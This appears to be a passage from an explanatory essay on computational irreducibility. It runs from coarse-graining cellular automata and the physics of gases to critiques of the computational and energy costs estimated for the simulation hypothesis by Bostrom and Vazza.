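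The most useful summary they found was for Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic, though this rule was not a candidate for irreducibility. Each black cell is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty and otherwise waits. The summary replaces each block of two cells with a single cell, colored white, grey or black for zero, one or two cars. The resulting coarse rule shows where the traffic jams are and how they move.

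Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that almost every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The rule table for large blocks is enormous, but a short program can generate it from the original table, so it must contain many regularities. They expected these regularities to make a valid projection likely, but had no proof. In their tests on random rules with various numbers of colours, the fraction with a block the rule never produces, like 01010 in Rule 110, approached 100% as the blocks grew. These cases give a blank coarse picture. In another test that excluded such projections, rules with shorter descriptions were still easier to coarse-grain, but those rules were artificial, not block versions of simpler rules.

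The argument from missing blocks can't work for Rule 30, because every block has a possible predecessor and so none is ever missing. To construct a predecessor, one can choose any colours for the two rightmost cells of the row above and work out the others from right to left, since Rule 30 lets one calculate a cell's left neighbour from the cell's current colour, its new colour and its right neighbour. The other 15 exceptions have the same property, in some cases with left and right exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these rules only because they lacked computing power, but this part of their evidence doesn't support that.

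### Gases and fluids

Physics has many coarse descriptions that keep what people care about. An office of 40 cubic metres contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air. *Prediction* (2010), which uses a figure of 10²⁵, points out that each molecule follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of the air obey a simple law, PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. Without tracking any molecules, we can calculate that warming the sealed office from 20°C to 30°C raises the pressure by about 3.4%.

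The gas law meets a weaker condition than the one Israeli and Goldenfeld set for an automaton's coarse rule, which must be exactly right for every starting row. The gas law is slightly wrong nearly all the time, and badly wrong for a few arrangements, such as one in which all the molecules are about to gather in a corner. Those arrangements are so rare that they don't matter in practice, and typical fluctuations in the air of an office are a few parts in 10¹⁴. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exactness because they saw no small quantity in an automaton that would limit the errors of an approximate rule.

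Fluid equations do the same for moving air. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and the equations describe it with five numbers: density, temperature and the three components of velocity. These summaries work because collisions can't create or destroy mass, momentum or energy, so the total of each in a small region changes only when some flows in or out. Collisions scramble the other details almost at once. Most elementary automata have no such obvious conserved quantity, but Rule 184 conserves the number of cars, which was the summary that worked.

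The success of gas laws and fluid equations shows that a system can be predictable as a whole even when its details aren't, but a coarse law may not have a shortcut. Idealised fluids can act as universal computers, and weather is chaotic. Forecasters replace the molecules with a grid of cells kilometres wide, but they still have to advance the grid step by step.

### Predictions from neural networks

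Neural networks might find approximate shortcuts that people have missed. For *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of one automaton's patterns, each 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a pattern, the network had to produce the second half. It got simple patterns right but complicated ones only roughly right, and further training seemed unlikely to help much. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), the smallest suitable networks also failed to learn to predict the Game of Life three or more steps ahead. Such failures are weak evidence of irreducibility, because they also depend on the network. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that the Game of Life, which networks often struggle to learn, becomes much easier when each unit applies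 a different formula to its inputs. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) found that some elementary rules are easy for a network to learn and others hard, even with identical training. A network can also succeed without finding a shortcut. The one in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) learned to produce the next row of Rule 110, which lets it run the automaton but not skip ahead.

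### Simulators outside the universe

Leaving details out matters most for the idea that our universe is a simulation running on a computer in some other universe. If our universe is irreducible, a program that produces its exact state must do about as much computation as the universe does. That minimum doesn't apply to a simulation that only has to look right to the people inside it.

A simulator that leaves details out has an easier task than a weather forecaster. Chaos eventually ruins a forecast because it has to match a real storm, whereas the simulator can invent any storm that is believable and agrees with what people have already observed.

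A simulator can't make up the results of some processes, because people inside the simulation can check them. In a simulated version of the LCS35 time-lock puzzle, anyone with the two prime factors could detect a made-up answer. The simulator would have to do all the squarings or use the factors, which it could copy from the simulated computer that created the puzzle. Irreducibility thus sets a minimum amount of computation for simulating any part of the world whose results people can verify.

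The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar exception for computers in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He wrote that a simulator could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant stars and galaxies to what people can observe of them, and fill in microscopic details only when someone looks. But it might have to simulate computers down to their individual logic elements, because people build them so that unobserved microscopic events produce results people can check.

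### The cost of simulating minds

Bostrom's paper argues that at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilisations like ours survive to become technologically mature, almost none of the mature ones run many simulations of their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. The argument needs such simulations to be cheap for a mature civilisation, so Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating the entire mental history of humanity:

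100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

He gave the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, but the difference hardly affects the argument. He cited an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, so even the highest figure would take it only 15 microseconds. Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the visible universe has performed is about 10¹²⁰.

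The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- A computer that reproduces the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps at the level of individual synapses, would have conscious experiences.
- Those computations take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure scales up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have reproduced, and the higher one comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire.
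- The rest of the world adds little to the cost.

The last assumption has the least support. Bostrom noted that the human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second, far less than the brain processes. But the number of bits that reach the senses doesn't measure the computation needed to produce them, just as the length of a Rule 30 row doesn't measure the computation needed to find it.

According to Neukart and colleagues, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder asked what program could recognise that a conscious being was about to look at something and fill in the details quickly without creating an inconsistency. She also argued that one can't generally ignore small-scale physics and still get the large scale right. Climate models, for instance, have to approximate everything smaller than their grid cells, and scientists can only know that these approximations work by comparing them with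 observations of the real climate.

Bostrom (2025) answered objections of this kind in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* by arguing that computer games already generate parts of their worlds only when a player reaches them, and that brains produce convincing dreams. A superintelligent simulator could invent details as needed. If it made a noticeable mistake, it could edit the memories of anyone who saw the mistake, or return to a saved state and try again. These measures would reduce the need for accuracy, but they would also take computation, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how much. His figure therefore covers only the brains, and simulating a convincing world for them might take more computation.

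### The cost of simulating the Earth

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated the cost of simulating the physical world instead. He started with the Bekenstein bound, a limit on the information in a region of radius R that contains energy E:

maximum information = 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits.

He then counted kT ln 2 of energy for each bit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit at temperature T. For T he used 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space.

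| Simulation | Smallest detail | Information | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.5 × 10⁵² J |
| Earth, reduced detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J |

The visible universe contains only about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, so a universe of the same size and kind couldn't begin the first simulation. A fully detailed Earth would take about as much energy as converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy would release, and Vazza expected every time step to take a similar amount.

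The reduced version needs only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes to start. Vazza based its resolution on neutrinos, particles that detectors record after they have passed through the whole planet. The most energetic one observed has a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, so Vazza reasoned that a simulation with coarser cells would contradict the measurements.

Speed is the obstacle here. Light crosses one of these cells in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ updates of every bit. Vazza took the fastest possible computer to be a black hole just large enough to store the data, which would be about a nanometre in radius. Depending on its temperature, it could update each bit between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 6 × 10¹⁷ times a second. One second on the simulated Earth would then take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million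 years, a slip in converting from seconds.)

These numbers are much less certain than they look. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information a region could contain, not the amount it does contain. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the figure for full detail allows nearly 10²⁵ bits for each atom. Vazza concedes that a system may need fewer bits than the maximum, but considers a reduction of several orders of magnitude implausible. The energy figure also assumes that bits are erased, and Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can in principle avoid erasing them. Vazza replies that correcting errors requires erasure, which is a good reason to expect some energy use, but not to assume that every bit is erased at every step.

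The time estimate assumes that the simulator computes every part of the planet at the resolution of the most energetic neutrino. If steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds were enough, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, the same black hole would need between three minutes and three and a half hours to simulate each second. A simulator could also compute the fine detail only for the few neutrinos that detectors record. Bostrom made this general point in reply to Vazza, writing that critiques assuming a complete simulation "miss the point".

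Edge and Brown (2026) made the same objection in a published commentary on Vazza's paper. In a popular account of it, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that a simulator has to produce experiences, not physics. They suggest that this may take little computation because people seem to take in only about 10 bits a second. That figure measures the information people's behaviour shows them using, not the computation their brains do, so it is weak evidence of how much computation a simulator would need. Their stronger complaint is that Vazza asserts, without showing it, that keeping many people's experiences consistent would soon require something like a simulation of the whole planet.

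### Simulators with other physics

Vazza's figures use our universe's constants, but a simulator's universe may have different ones. To explore this, Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with random values for the speed of light, the strength of gravity and four other constants, each varying over 40 orders of magnitude. In some of them, the reduced Earth could run in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, with both time and power rescaled to suit that universe. The constants had to differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and Vazza didn't try to work out whether life could exist in those universes. His calculation is therefore evidence only against simulators who share our physics.

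Bostrom agrees that another universe might allow far more powerful computers, and even complete simulations. He still thinks we are unlikely to be in a complete one, because the same computing power could run a far larger number of simplified ones. This assumes that simulators would prefer many simplified simulations to a few complete ones, and nobody knows what they would prefer.

We can't make estimates like these if the simulator's physical laws are fundamentally different from ours. Vazza compares our position to that of conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man*, who could never infer gravity or a third dimension from their maze. Irreducibility would still limit an exact simulation if the simulator's computer could do only what a Turing machine can. The simulation would take the same number of steps, although each might require almost no resources. But the physical Church–Turing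 thesis is a claim about our universe, and in a universe where it is false, a machine might find our exact future without going through those steps.
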